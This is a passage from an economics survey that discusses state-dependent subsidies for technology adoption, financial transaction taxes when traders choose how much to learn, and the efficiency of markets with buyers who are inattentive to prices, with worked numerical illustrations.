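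This failure arises partly because the model has a continuum of firms. With a million firms, one adoption in the good state would still be worth about 2 to the others combined, and a payment equal to this contribution would be almost the same as the Pigouvian subsidy. But to calculate the payment directly, the government would have to compare total output with and without one firm's adoption, and the difference would be tiny relative to the totals. If it instead tied each firm's payoff to average welfare, a correct adoption would earn the firm only three millionths. The government could calculate the Pigouvian subsidy from just the overall pattern of adoption and employment.

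Bergemann and Välimäki also show that when one participant's information matters for the others' values, efficient learning and efficient decisions cannot in general both be achieved. This is an obstacle in the adoption model even with few firms, because all firms face the same Θ and each firm's signal would be useful to the rest. Colombo and colleagues' government avoids the problem because it never asks firms what they have learned. It leaves the decision to them and settles the payment once Θ is known.

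### What the government must observe and promise

The government needs to know Θ to pay the subsidy, but not until after firms decide. Colombo and colleagues point out that it can then infer Θ from firms' output, the labour they used and the production function. In Colombo, Femminis and Pavan (2024), an earlier version of the paper, the spillover helps all firms equally and multiplies their output by (1 + βN)^α. The externality is then αβC/(1 + βN), where C is total output, so the government only needs to observe output and adoption. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.5, the subsidy would be 8.3 percent of average output per firm if 40 percent of firms adopted, and 7.1 percent if 80 percent did. The total amount would still be larger in the second case if output were at least 17 percent higher.

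α and β are hard to estimate. No public statistic measures how much one firm's adoption raises another's output, and firms may adopt together only because they face the same conditions. The illustration suggests that moderate errors need not be serious. If the government overestimated the externality by half and paid 3 in the good state, firms would choose an accuracy of 0.85. If it underestimated the externality by half and paid 1, they would choose 0.75. Welfare would be about 0.44 in both cases, still higher than under a correctly chosen constant subsidy. But if the government paid only 0.5, firms would neither learn nor adopt, and the whole gain would be lost.

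The government must also base the payment on the revenue of adopting firms in general, not on each firm's own revenue. Otherwise firms would have a reason to change their prices to collect a larger subsidy. Colombo and colleagues prove that a firm's payment can depend on its own revenue only through the ordinary subsidy that offsets market power.

The government can keep its promise more easily in this model than the central bank can in Paciello and Wiederholt's, where the bank is always tempted to abandon its announced policy. After firms have adopted, the government gains nothing by withholding the subsidy, because this would only move money within a representative household. The government also makes its announcement before Θ is drawn, so the announcement reveals nothing that the government knows and firms do not.

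This conclusion depends on a lump-sum tax, which raises money without distorting anyone's behaviour. If taxes cause losses, a government can save money by breaking its promise once firms have adopted. In the illustration, firms that expected this would not learn or adopt. Losses from taxation can also change which subsidy is better. The state-dependent subsidy costs 0.30 more per firm than the constant one and raises welfare by 0.05 more, so it is worse if each unit of revenue causes a loss of more than about 0.17.

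A cheaper state-dependent policy may be available. If the government pays adopters 1.4 in the good state and charges them 0.6 in the bad state, the gap is still 2, so firms still choose an accuracy of 0.8. Average spending is 0.50, the same as under the constant subsidy. This works because the signals in the illustration are either good or bad. With more varied signals, a firm that believed the good state was 55 percent likely should adopt but would stay out.

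Subsidies that depend on the state may also have to account for benefits over a longer period. In the simplest reading of the model, firms that do not adopt now do so later, when adoption is free, and today's decisions do not affect later profits. If firms learn by using the technology, early adoption continues to benefit other firms, and the subsidy has to include these later benefits.

### Sticky prices

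In the main model, firms set prices after Θ becomes public, so their private information affects only adoption. The online supplement to the final paper covers sticky prices, which firms must set before they know Θ. Colombo and colleagues develop this case at length in the 2024 version. Households cannot spend more than the money in circulation, which the central bank varies with the state according to a rule it announces in advance.

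Firms should use their signals to decide whether to adopt, but not to set prices. Firms that have adopted all have the same costs, so it would be wasteful for their prices to differ just because their signals do. The central bank must therefore choose a rule under which a firm's best price depends only on whether it has adopted. It adjusts the money supply so that spending changes with Θ by as much as efficient production requires at these prices. Firms would then not want to change their prices even if they could do so after learning Θ.

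The average price still falls in good states, because more firms have adopted and adopters charge less. Under this monetary rule, the subsidies from the main model remain optimal. The central bank does not need to know the cost of learning either, since it can calculate the right money supply from firms' adoption and employment decisions.

With markup shocks, the central bank wanted firms to learn nothing. Here, firms' knowledge of Θ is valuable because it guides adoption, so the bank only prevents that knowledge from affecting prices.

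### When firms learn from earlier adopters

All firms in the model decide at the same time, so none can learn from another's choice. In practice, a firm may watch others before it decides, and a subsidy can make their choices less informative. *Hidden Eligibility and the Credibility of Adoption* (Lukyanov and Zolotarev, 2026) studies this problem with an early user, who has a private signal of fixed accuracy, and a late user, who sees only whether the early user adopted. The government offers a rebate to a share of early users, and the rebate must be large enough that eligible users adopt even after a bad signal. An adoption may therefore reflect either a good signal or the rebate.

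Suppose that the signal is right 80 percent of the time, the two states are equally likely, and adoption is worthwhile if the probability of the good state is at least 60 percent. If no one is eligible for the rebate, seeing an early adoption raises the late user's estimate of that probability from 50 to 80 percent. If half of early users are eligible, the estimate rises only to 60 percent, just enough for the late user to imitate. If more than half are eligible, imitation stops. As the advantage of early adoption grows, the best programme therefore jumps from a small one that preserves imitation to a large one that ends it.

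Lukyanov and Zolotarev find that the government can do better by revealing eligibility in some cases but not others. If 70 percent of early users are eligible in this example, it can publicly certify four sevenths of the eligible users. Late users then find adoption by someone without a certificate convincing enough to imitate. This helps only if the benefit to others from late adoption outweighs the late user's expected loss from imitating someone who adopted for the rebate. If the government could also subsidise late users, it might have no reason to hide anyone's eligibility.

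The rebate does harm because eligible users stop acting on their signals. A subsidy that depends on the state would still give them a reason to act on those signals. In the two-state illustration, an observer who saw a single adoption would put the probability of the good state at 70 percent under the constant subsidy and at 80 percent under the state-dependent one. Making adoption more informative would be a further advantage of paying more in good states, but early adopters would then be providing information to later ones, and a subsidy equal to the production spillover would not reward them for it. Colombo and colleagues leave the combination of production spillovers, learning from others and acquired information to future research.

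## Taxing trades in financial markets

Traders learn from one another through the price. When a trader with good news about a company buys its shares, the price rises, and others can infer that someone had good news. Others therefore get part of the benefit of each trader's research without paying for it, which is the usual argument for subsidising research. Some economists think that traders already put too much effort into outguessing one another, and would rather tax their trades.

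The best-known tax proposal comes from James Tobin, in a 1978 address reprinted as *A Proposal for Monetary Reform* (Tobin, 2003). He wanted governments to agree on a tax of, say, 1 percent on every exchange of one currency for another, to "throw some sand in the wheels" of currency markets. Moving money abroad and back would cost 2 percent, so an investor who did this over three months would need an annual return 8 percentage points higher than at home. The tax would barely affect long-term investors. Tobin mainly wanted to give central banks more freedom to set interest rates for their own economies. He also doubted that currency prices carried much information, because he thought traders were mostly guessing what other traders would think.

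Pavan and colleagues study both proposals in a model where traders decide how much to learn. They find that traders may learn and trade too much or too little, and that a simple proportional tax is the wrong remedy in either case.

### Signals, schedules and prices

Many small traders can buy an asset whose value θ nobody knows. A trader who buys x units at price p gains

(θ − p)·x − (λ/2)·x²,

where λ measures the cost of taking a large position. A negative x is a short sale. The supply of the asset comes from outside the group, for instance from a treasury that auctions bonds, and the price is α − u + β·(average trade). The supply shock u is random.

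Before trading, each trader buys an amount of information y and receives the signal

s = θ + (η + e)/√y.

The noise e differs from trader to trader, but η is the same for everyone, because traders read many of the same reports and those reports contain errors. Each trader then submits a demand schedule, which states how much to buy at every possible price, much like a set of limit orders on a stock exchange. The best schedule is

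x = (E[θ | s, p] − p)/λ,

and in equilibrium it takes the form x = a·s + b − h·p. The coefficient a is the response to private information. The coefficient h can have either sign. A higher price makes the asset more expensive, but it also suggests that other traders have good news. If the second effect is stronger, h is negative and traders buy more at higher prices.

The price tells traders as much about θ as the signal

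z = θ + η/√y − u/(βa).

The supply shock keeps the price from revealing everything that traders collectively know. Without this or some other noise, the model would run into a paradox that Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz described in 1980. If prices revealed everything traders knew, nobody would pay for information, but then prices would have nothing to reveal. The paradox shows that traders need some reward for learning, but not whether the reward they get is the right size.

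### Why traders respond too little or too much

The planner in this model chooses the traders' schedules, within the limits of constrained efficiency, and counts the payoffs of both traders and suppliers. For any given a, traders choose the same b and h as the planner would, so their only possible mistake is to respond too strongly or too weakly to private signals.

The learning externality makes traders' response too weak, as it did for firms that learn from prices and output. If all traders raised a, the last term in z would shrink and the price would become a more accurate signal of θ, but no single trader takes this benefit into account.

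The pecuniary externality makes traders respond too strongly to their own signals. When noise in those signals leads traders to buy more, the price changes, which changes the holdings of everyone whose demand schedule depends on it. Suppose λ and β are both 1. If all traders overvalue the asset by one unit, the price rises and discourages buying, so each buys only half a unit too much, at a social loss of ¼ per trader. If half overvalue it by one unit and half undervalue it by one unit, the price does not move, so each trader's position is wrong by a full unit and the loss is ½ per trader. Individual mistakes are therefore more harmful than shared ones. A trader's own signal contains individual noise and the price does not, so the planner wants traders to rely less on their signals. Traders consider only the total size of their own mistakes, not whether others share them.

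In equilibrium a equals 1/(λΛ), where 1/Λ is the weight that a trader's best estimate of θ gives to the private signal once the price is known. The planner would choose

a = 1/(λ(Λ + Δ + Ξ)),

where Δ is negative and represents the learning externality, and Ξ is positive and represents the pecuniary one. In the following illustration, y, α, β, λ and the variances of θ, u and e are all 1, and the variance of the shared noise η is ¼. At the planner's optimum, Λ is 2.37, Δ is −0.33 and Ξ is 1.12, so a should be 0.32. Traders choose 0.41, which is 29 percent too high.

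Pavan and colleagues prove that the slope of traders' demand schedules shows which externality is larger. If traders buy less at higher prices, the pecuniary externality dominates and they respond too strongly to their signals. If they buy more at higher prices, they are learning a lot from the price, so the learning externality dominates and they respond too weakly. The two externalities cancel out exactly when demand does not depend on the price. Earlier work that took traders' information as given, including Vives's *Endogenous Public Information and Welfare in Market Games*, had linked inefficient use of information in such markets to a Tobin-style tax.

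### What happens as information gets cheaper

When traders already know a lot, a more informative price adds little, so the learning externality matters less relative to the pecuniary one. In the 2025 version of their paper, Pavan and colleagues simulated the model 1,000 times with randomly drawn parameters. In every simulation, traders either learned too little and responded too weakly or learned too much and responded too strongly. As the cost of information falls, the market moves from the first case to the second. Prices also go from containing too little information to containing too much, meaning that the last bit of accuracy costs more than it is worth.

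This pattern has limits. In one of the paper's figures, λ, β and the variances of θ, η and e are 1, and the variance of u is 1/30. The formulas then imply that the learning externality dominates only when y is between about 0.6 and 3.9. Below that range, traders know so little that the price can reveal almost nothing. If the variance of u were above 1/24, the pecuniary externality would dominate at every y, so making information easier to acquire would not change the direction of the error.

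The errors can also be small. With the values from that figure, traders respond 1.4 percent too weakly when y is 1 and 0.7 percent too strongly when y is 5. Both externalities disappear as signals become perfect. The theory therefore predicts that traders eventually learn too much as information becomes easier to acquire, but not that the problem keeps getting worse.

### The private and the social value of precision

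Suppose that traders could somehow be trusted to submit the efficient schedules. They would still buy the wrong amount of information. Let S be the variance of the shared noise η and I the variance of the individual noise e, and let q = a/(1 + βh). The value of slightly more information is then

private value = [(β + λ)·a·q·S + λ·a²·I]/(2y²)

social value = [(β + λ)·q²·S + λ·a²·I]/(2y²).

The difference comes from how the price reacts to shared noise. If *η* makes every signal one unit too high, each trader wants to buy *a* more units at any price. The price rises, and the average purchase increases by *q* units. The last unit bought then loses (*β* + *λ*)·*q*. A single trader who avoided the error would buy *a* fewer units, because the price doesn't react to one person. If all traders avoided it, the price would also fall, and each would buy *q* fewer units. When *h* is positive, *q* is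 smaller than *a*, so traders gain more from learning than society does, and when *h* is negative, they gain less.

In the illustration, the private value is 0.064 and the social value is 0.058. If all noise were individual, S would be zero and the two values would be equal. Most earlier models assume that all noise is individual because this makes them easier to solve. A researcher using one of them would wrongly conclude that traders who trade efficiently also learn efficiently.

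The formulas also help interpret the Grossman-Stiglitz paradox. If the variance of u in the illustration falls from 1 to 1/1000, the price reveals almost everything traders know. The private value of information under efficient schedules is then 0.020, less than half of its social value of 0.045. The case for subsidising research is therefore strongest in markets close to the conditions of the paradox, where supply is very predictable and traders can learn a lot from the price. It does not extend to markets where random supply shocks dominate.

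### A tax on price and individual volume

If information is given, a tax can make trading efficient. Each trader pays

(δ/2)·x² − t₀·x + t·p·x.

The first term raises or lowers the cost of large positions, which corrects a. The other two keep b and h at their efficient values. When the pecuniary externality dominates, δ is positive, so the tax is progressive and traders respond less to their signals. When the learning externality dominates, δ is negative and the tax encourages them to respond more.

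When traders choose how much to learn, a tax on price and individual volume cannot make both trading and learning efficient, except by coincidence, because making trading efficient already determines δ, t₀ and t. In the illustration, the tax that makes trading efficient when y is 1 gives information a private value of 0.085, compared with a social value of 0.058. A progressive tax makes noisy trades more expensive, which gives traders another reason to avoid noise.

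This last effect does not depend on shared noise. Pavan and colleagues conclude that the trading tax would also make learning efficient if all noise were individual. But in their expression for taxed traders, the individual-noise term has λ + δ, where the social value has λ. Learning would therefore still be inefficient unless δ were zero.

Suppose that information costs 0.029·y², so that the planner wants y to be 1. The table shows what traders do under each policy. Losses are in thousandths, include the cost of learning, and are relative to a market in which everyone knows θ for free.

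| Policy | Information bought (y) | Response to signals (a) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 1.35 | 0.47 | 207.0 |
| Proportional tax of 10 percent | 1.35 | 0.47 | 208.5 |
| Best trading tax if y stayed at 1.35 | 1.22 | 0.36 | 196.6 |
| Efficient trading and learning | 1.00 | 0.32 | 194.1 |

A regulator who measured y before the reform and treated it as fixed would choose the tax in the third row and expect a loss of 200.0. The actual loss would be smaller, because the tax also discourages some of the excessive learning, but traders would still buy 22 percent too much information. Designing the tax for y = 1 instead hardly helps, since traders would then choose y = 1.21.

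### Two ways to correct learning as well

If the regulator can verify what traders spend on information, it can add a separate tax or subsidy on that spending. In the illustration, the right tax is 0.026 per unit of y, or about 45 percent of what the last unit costs. In a market where the learning externality dominates, the regulator should subsidise information instead. Either policy could work for purchased data, but not for the hours an analyst spends thinking about it.

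The other solution is to make each trader's marginal tax rate depend on the total volume of trade. Traders do not know this volume when they submit their schedules, so their signals also help them predict their tax rate. Suppose the rate rises with volume. At any given price, a trader with a favorable signal infers that supply was high, since otherwise the good news would have pushed the price up further. High supply means high volume and therefore a higher tax rate. The expected tax offsets part of the gain from good news, which makes the signal less valuable. The regulator can choose the volume term to correct learning and then adjust the other terms to keep trading efficient.

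In the illustration, a volume term of 1.26 lowers the private value of information from 0.085 to the efficient 0.058. If the variance of the shared noise were 1 instead of ¼, the volume term would have to be about 3.2. The rest of the tax would then have to subsidise large positions so heavily that traders would want to trade without limit. The solution therefore seems to also require that the gap in learning incentives is not too large.

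To set the coefficients in either solution, the regulator must know the variances of all the shocks and how much traders should learn, which depends on what learning costs. The state-contingent subsidy for technology adoption didn't require this knowledge because the government could calculate the subsidy from firms' behaviour afterwards.

A cruder alternative is to ban schedules and make traders fix their quantities before they know the price. This would remove both externalities, and traders would learn and trade efficiently under this restriction. But their trades could no longer adjust to supply shocks or to what others know. In the illustration, the loss would rise to 386, almost twice the loss with no policy.

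### Why a proportional tax does harm

Under a proportional tax, a trader who buys x units at price p pays t·p·x in tax. The tax changes how much traders buy at each price, but not how well their signals and the price predict θ. They therefore respond to their signals as before. They also acquire the same amount of information, because its value comes from predicting θ better. Only b and h change, and these were already at their best values given a. Pavan and colleagues conclude that the best proportional tax is zero, whichever externality dominates.

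This is a weaker argument against Tobin's proposal than it may seem. In the formula, a short seller has a negative x and so receives money from the government, whereas actual transaction taxes do not pay people to sell. A tax on every trade regardless of direction would discourage small trades altogether, which the formula does not capture. The model also has only one trading date, so it excludes the short round trips that Tobin wanted to deter, and it has no central bank, whose freedom he wanted to protect. The result does rule out the idea that a proportional tax corrects excessive learning simply by making trading more expensive.

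### Evidence from actual taxes

France introduced a 0.2 percent tax on purchases of large companies' shares in 2012, and Italy and Spain followed with similar taxes. Colliard and Hoffmann (2017), in *Financial Transaction Taxes, Market Composition, and Liquidity*, used the French tax to test the claim that such taxes improve markets by driving out the wrong traders, and found no support for it. Shares did move from short-term to long-term investors, as Tobin would have hoped, but lower trading volume made the market less liquid.

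*The Impact of Financial Transaction Taxes on Stock Markets* (Eichfelder, Noack and Noth 2022) finds that most of the fall in trading after the French tax was temporary, though it reports that other studies generally find a lasting fall of at least 10 percent. It also finds weak evidence of lower volatility and no sign that prices became more or less efficient. The efficiency result fits the prediction that a proportional tax leaves the information in prices unchanged, but it is a weak test because a small tax might have no visible effect under many theories.

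Traders may also move to other markets. After Sweden introduced a transaction tax in the 1980s, 60 percent of the trading in its eleven most traded shares moved to London. Cipriani, Guarino and Uthemann (2022) mention this case in *Financial Transaction Taxes and the Informational Efficiency of Financial Markets*. They estimated a trading model on 60 New York stocks from 2017, a year without such a tax, and simulated the effect of one. In the model, some traders have private information and others trade for reasons such as hedging. The tax drives out more of the second group, who are generally more sensitive to costs. Informed traders then account for a larger share of trading, and for almost all stocks the price moves closer to the asset's true value. Yet welfare falls, because people with good reasons to trade no longer do so. For a few stocks, mostly of smaller companies, the tax can stop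 informed traders from trading at all, and the price may never reach the true value.

These simulations support the view that more informative prices do not necessarily mean higher welfare. They also show that a tax can change the information in prices if it changes who trades. This cannot happen in Pavan and colleagues' model, because all the traders are alike and the supply is untaxed. But Cipriani and colleagues hold the accuracy of traders' signals fixed, so their results leave out any effect of a tax on how much traders learn. None of these studies measures how much traders spend on learning, so whether traders learn too much or too little in practice remains open.

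### Who gains, and what prices are for

An efficient policy may still make either the traders or the suppliers worse off, because the planner adds up everyone's payoffs with equal weight. If investors differ, each group may need its own tax schedule, which would be harder to run and would give investors a reason to misreport their group.

The model's most important limitation is probably that prices matter only to the people who trade the asset. In reality, a company may look at its share price when deciding whether to build a factory, and a lender may use it to judge whether the company can repay a loan. More informative prices would then have benefits that neither externality captures. If these benefits were large, information that looks excessive in the model could still be worth its cost, and a tax designed to discourage acquiring it could do harm. Pavan and colleagues suggest adding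 such investment and lending decisions to the model, as well as several assets and trading periods.

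## Markets in which buyers are inattentive to prices

Traders in Pavan and colleagues' model see the price and can adjust their purchases to it, but many shoppers overlook a price rise or buy based on the price they remember from last month. Sims worried that if people are inattentive to prices, prices "cannot play their usual market-clearing role". Other economists have gone further and argued that inattention overturns the first welfare theorem, which says that when markets are complete and competitive, no one can be made better off without someone else being made worse off.

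In the cases so far, inattention came with another imperfection, such as market power, a spillover or a contest between investors. Angeletos and Sastry remove these and ask whether inattention alone gives a government reason to intervene. Their answer depends on what makes prices hard to follow.

### Coconuts and money

The simplest economy has many identical people and two goods, coconuts and money. A person who consumes x coconuts and y units of money has utility x − x²/2 + y. Everyone starts with the same random endowment of ξ coconuts, which has mean 0 and variance 1. It is best read as the harvest's deviation from its usual level. People trade coconuts at price p, and their consumption of money adjusts so that they always meet their budgets.

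A fully attentive person buys coconuts until the last one is worth its price p, and so consumes 1 − p. Since people must together consume the whole harvest, the price is 1 − ξ.

An inattentive person consumes 1 minus an estimate of the price. Suppose that buyers' average estimate moves by a fraction m of any price change. This m is the attention weight, and the cost of a bit of attention, which was m in earlier sections, is κ here. If p̄ is the mean price, the average estimate is p̄ + m·(p − p̄), and the market clears when

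1 − p̄ − m·(p − p̄) = ξ.

Averaging both sides over all harvests gives p̄ = 1, so

p = 1 − ξ/m.

When m is ½, buyers notice only half of any price change. The market still clears, but the price is 1 − 2ξ and swings twice as much as under full attention. If the harvest is one coconut per person larger, buyers' average estimate of the price has to fall by one unit before they will eat the extra coconut, so the price itself has to fall by two.

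Inattention also misallocates coconuts across people. Everyone should eat ξ, but those who underestimate the price eat more and those who overestimate it eat less. The variance of consumption across people is 1/m − 1, and the average loss of utility is half of that, or ½ when m is ½.

### Why a planner cannot do better

A planner who takes attention costs into account has to compare the losses from excess volatility and misallocation with the cost of reducing them before deciding whether to intervene.

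A person who pays attention to the price can buy more coconuts when they are cheap. If this person's attention weight is m and everyone else's is M, the benefit is m times half the variance of the price, or m/(2M²). The marginal benefit of attention is therefore 1/(2M²), which is larger when others are less attentive because the price then varies more. An attention weight of m requires ½·log₂(1/(1 − m)) bits, so if each bit costs κ, the marginal cost is κ/(2·ln 2·(1 − m)). When κ is 1.39 and everyone chooses m = ½, the marginal benefit and the marginal cost are both 2.

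The planner must also consider how each person's attention affects others. If people look more closely at the price, it swings less, which changes what everyone pays and receives. But for any harvest, people on average consume what they started with. A price change therefore only moves money between those who bought too many coconuts and those who bought too few, and in this economy a unit of money is worth the same to everyone. The effects on others cancel out, so the planner would choose the same attention weight as the market. The table shows the losses relative to an economy in which everyone knows the price for free.

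| Attention weight | Price fall per extra coconut | Loss from misallocation | Attention cost | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.50 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.19 |
| 0.6 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.06 | 2.30 | 2.36 |

A planner who left out the fourth column would push attention as high as possible. (Whether attention costs belong in welfare is a separate dispute, which matters most for sales taxes.)

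The market would also be efficient if people's information about the harvest were fixed rather than chosen, whatever the value of m. The government should therefore leave this market alone under both planning problems, but the two predict different effects if it does intervene. Suppose that a public buffer stock halves the standard deviation of the harvest. With m fixed at ½, the standard deviation of the price would fall from 2 to 1. But when harvests vary less, people have less reason to watch the price, so m falls to 0.30 and the standard deviation of the price falls only to 1.69. An analyst who took m as given would overestimate the fall in price volatility and underestimate the benefit of the policy. The total loss falls from 1.19 to 0.65, rather than to the 0.82 it would reach if attention stayed the same, because people put less effort into watching the price.

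### Invariance

The result for the coconut economy extends to economies with any number of goods, several types of consumers, and firms that are also inattentive. In this general model, people try to learn about prices and the state of nature, which covers everything that affects tastes, endowments and technology. The planner faces the limits of constrained efficiency but can replace the prices with any other message that depends on the state, such as rounded prices or a colour code.

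Market outcomes are efficient in this setting if attention costs are invariant. This means that relabeling or rescaling prices does not change the cost of a signal, as long as the signal remains equally informative about the state. Merging two states that the signal does not distinguish must not change its cost either.

Angeletos and Sastry illustrate the condition with a cost that violates it. There are two equally likely states, and the price is 3 in one and 5 in the other. A buyer can make an observation that is off by at most η, at a cost of 1/(η + 1). With η = 1, the buyer can always tell the two prices apart, at a cost of ½. If the prices were 4 and 5, the buyer would need η = ½, which costs ⅔. In both cases the buyer learns which state has occurred, but the cost is higher when the prices are closer together. With a cost per bit, telling the states apart would take one bit in either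 case, because mutual information depends only on how well the signal separates the states, not on the prices in them.

### The welfare theorem in two steps

The first step leaves prices as they are and turns the inattentive economy into a "twin" economy with attentive people. Consider the amount of each good that people of one type consume on average in each state. Some way of paying attention and choosing consumption delivers these averages with the highest utility, net of attention costs. This highest net utility becomes the twin's utility function. In the coconut economy, a person who consumes s·ξ coconuts on average has the twin utility

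max over m of [−s²/(2m) − c(m)],

where c(m) is the cost of attention. The twin is an ordinary consumer with unusual tastes, and firms' attention costs similarly become part of their technology.

The textbook proof now applies. Suppose another allocation made one type better off and none worse off. The type that gains could not have afforded its new basket at the market prices, or it would have bought it. No other type's new basket can cost less than its old one. Together, the new baskets therefore cost more than everything the economy owns and produces. But firms were already maximising the value of their production, so the new allocation is impossible. This step works for any attention cost.

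In the second step, the planner can also change the message. If information costs are invariant, learning a given amount about the state takes the same effort whatever message people see, so the twin's tastes and technology do not depend on the message. The planner can therefore achieve anything with market prices as the message that it could achieve with a different message, and we know from the first step that this cannot improve on the market.

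If people track only the state of nature, the second step is unnecessary, because nobody's behaviour can change what others are trying to learn. In an early version of their paper, Angeletos and Sastry point out that many models of rational inattention, including Paciello and Wiederholt's, make this assumption. The inefficiencies in those models come from inattention combined with other distortions, such as missing markets or firms with market power.

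### Cognitive externalities

When invariance fails, people's choices can make prices easier or harder for others to follow. Angeletos and Sastry call this a cognitive externality. It differs from the externalities in asset markets, where traders see prices perfectly and use them to learn about fundamentals.

Similar prices may be hard to tell apart. A shopper may miss a change from $1.99 to $2.00 but notice one from $2.00 to $2.10. Suppose that buyers see the price plus noise and that the cost of attention equals the precision of this signal. In terms of attention weights, the cost is M²·m/(1 − m). It rises with average attention M because attentive buyers make prices less volatile, and smaller price changes are harder to detect. Each buyer's attention therefore raises the cost of attention for everyone else, so buyers are too attentive. They choose m = 0.56, while a planner who could regulate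 attention would choose 0.50 and accept more volatile prices.

Attention may instead cost more when prices are volatile, because people have more to keep track of. Angeletos and Sastry assume that the cost equals the reduction in the buyer's uncertainty about the price, measured as a variance. But the benefit of attention in the coconut economy is only half that reduction, so nobody would pay attention and no price would clear the market. Their point still holds if the marginal cost rises with attention. Suppose that the cost is half the variance of the price times m². People then choose m = ½ however volatile the price is. If everyone instead paid full attention, the variance of the price would fall to a quarter of its previous level, attention would cost the same as before, and every coconut would reach the right person. People pay too little attention here because no one considers that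 their attention benefits others by making prices less volatile.

| Cost of attention | Attention chosen | Attention the planner wants | Total loss in the market | Total loss under the planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per bit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| Similar prices hard to tell apart | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Volatile prices costly to follow | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The planner in the table regulates only attention. In the second row, a planner who could also change the message would make it vary more than the market price. Taken literally, this row's cost function implies that quoting prices in cents instead of dollars would divide the cost of attention by 10,000, so it cannot hold for every change of units. It is more plausible as a description of how people compare prices within a familiar range. In the third row, the planner would make the message vary less than the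 price. If people find a price easier to follow when it takes the same value in many states, the planner may even want to hold some prices constant or close some markets.

A market can be efficient even when invariance fails. Market prices could happen to be the easiest to follow, or a change that helps some people could hurt others. Angeletos and Sastry prove inefficiency only when some transformation of prices lowers attention costs for at least one group and raises them for none. This condition is easy to satisfy if everyone has the same kind of difficulty, but harder if some shoppers struggle with small price differences and others with large swings.

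### Equilibria with shared mistakes

The third kind of inefficiency arises even when the effort of learning is proportional to the number of bits learned, if only bits about the price count. We can add a sunspot, a random variable v that affects neither tastes nor endowments, to the coconut economy. Let v have mean 0 and variance 1. If learning about v takes no effort unless it reveals something about the price, a person loses nothing by replacing some of the private noise in a signal with v. When everyone does this, people share some of their mistakes, so demand and the price depend on v.

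Shared mistakes are less harmful than private ones here, because they do not spread coconuts unevenly across people. Angeletos and Sastry find a continuum of equilibria that can be ranked by welfare, and the original equilibrium without v is the worst. With κ still equal to 1.39, the price in one of the others is

p = 1 − ξ + 1.41·v.

Each person's signal reveals the harvest exactly and nothing about v. It explains a third of the variance of the price, so it carries only 0.29 bits of information about the price. Everyone eats ξ, and the total loss falls from 1.19 to 0.41. The price moves with v, but these movements do no harm because nobody notices them.

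This result depends on the odd assumption that people can learn the whole harvest at almost no cost as long as the price contains enough irrelevant noise. If the cost covers everything a person learns about ξ, v and the price, the sunspot disappears from the price and the only equilibrium is the efficient one. The example is most useful as a warning to modellers that using mutual information is not enough to satisfy invariance, because it also matters which variables the information is about.

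### Which interventions follow

The best policy depends on the cost function for attention. If similar prices are hard to tell apart, the government should make price differences larger. If volatile prices take more attention to follow, it should stabilise or simplify prices. In the sunspot economy, it should help people coordinate on a better equilibrium, even if this makes prices noisier. If costs are invariant and markets are complete, it should do none of these things.

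A tax is one way to change how prices behave. Suppose that buyers pay a flat tax τ on top of the price and that the government returns the revenue in equal shares. Buyers now consume 1 − (1 + τ) times their estimate of the pre-tax price, and market clearing gives

p = (1 − ξ/m)/(1 + τ).

A tax therefore makes the pre-tax price less volatile, and a subsidy makes it more volatile. When volatile prices are hard to follow, a 10 percent tax raises attention from 0.50 to 0.61 and lowers the total loss from 1.00 to 0.74. When similar prices are hard to tell apart, a 10 percent subsidy lowers the loss from 0.79 to 0.73. Angeletos and Sastry recommend a subsidy in the first case and a tax in the second, but their formula for the price implies the opposite.

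These policies work only if buyers watch the pre-tax price. The final price, including tax, is 1 − ξ/m at any tax rate, because the supply of coconuts is fixed and people consume exactly that supply at only one final price. So if buyers watch the final price, a flat tax doesn't change how hard that price is to follow.

A government would also have to know which cost function describes its citizens, since choosing the wrong one would make matters worse. Laboratory experiments mostly reject invariance, but they test how people perceive things like coloured balls on a screen. Angeletos and Sastry note that much less research exists on how the scale or volatility of prices affects consumers and firms, and they consider departures from invariance plausible in both directions. Until there is better evidence, the theory gives a reason to study how people read prices, but only a weak reason for taxes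 or subsidies.

### Hayek's argument about prices

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that markets economise on knowledge, and he was struck by "how little the individual participants need to know" to act correctly. If a tin mine closes, for example, users of tin do not need to know why tin has become scarce, because the higher price gives them a reason to use less.

Under invariance, no other message improves on market prices, but a blank message would do equally well, so the welfare theorem supports Hayek less than it seems to. A person who learned about the harvest directly would use exactly as much attention as one who learned about the price, and would make the same choices on average. Prices therefore don't reduce the attention anyone uses, though they still give people the right incentives and clear the market.

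Prices save attention only if the price of umbrellas is easier to learn than the probability of rain. This is surely often true, and it is what Hayek had in mind. But it means that the attention needed to learn something depends on how the information is packaged, which violates invariance, and some other package might be easier still. So when prices do economise on knowledge, a planner may be able to improve on them. Within a common class of cost functions, only mutual information, which is Sims's measure of attention, satisfies invariance. Angeletos and Sastry therefore conclude that Hayek's claim, as they state it, is valid only if Sims's measure is.

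This is a narrow version of Hayek's argument. The planner in the theorem knows the state of nature and can send any message about it, while Hayek's main objection to central planning was that no planner could ever gather that knowledge. Angeletos and Sastry say that their results do not address this broader argument. Their results also do not contradict earlier work by Leonid Hurwicz and others, who showed that markets reach efficient outcomes by communicating the smallest possible number of variables, because a message with few variables can still be hard to follow.

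### Learning about what others do

The same condition matters outside markets. Hébert and La'O (2023), in *Information Acquisition, Efficiency, and Nonfundamental Volatility*, study games in which people want to match both a fundamental θ and the average action of others, and can learn about either. In the leading example of their working paper, Hébert and La'O (2020), a person who takes action a when the average action is A receives

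−(1 − r)·(a − θ)² − r·(a − A)².

Unlike in Morris and Shin's contest, nobody gains when other people's actions are far apart, so people use the information they have efficiently. They also acquire the right amount of information if they can learn only about θ, whatever the cost function. If they can also learn about the average action, efficiency requires that the cost of information not depend on how that action behaves.

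Hébert and La'O's alternative to mutual information is a cost based on Fisher information, under which large movements are easier to detect than small ones. If the average action in the game moves by α for each unit of θ, a signal of given precision about θ has a cost proportional to 1/(1 + α²). When α rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cost falls by 24 percent. People who respond more strongly to what they know therefore reduce others' cost of learning, and since they ignore this benefit, they learn too little. In the coconut economy, a similar cost made people learn too much, because attention makes a market price less responsive to the harvest, whereas it makes the average action in the game more responsive to θ. A policymaker therefore needs to know which variable people find hard to observe and whether attention makes it move more or less.

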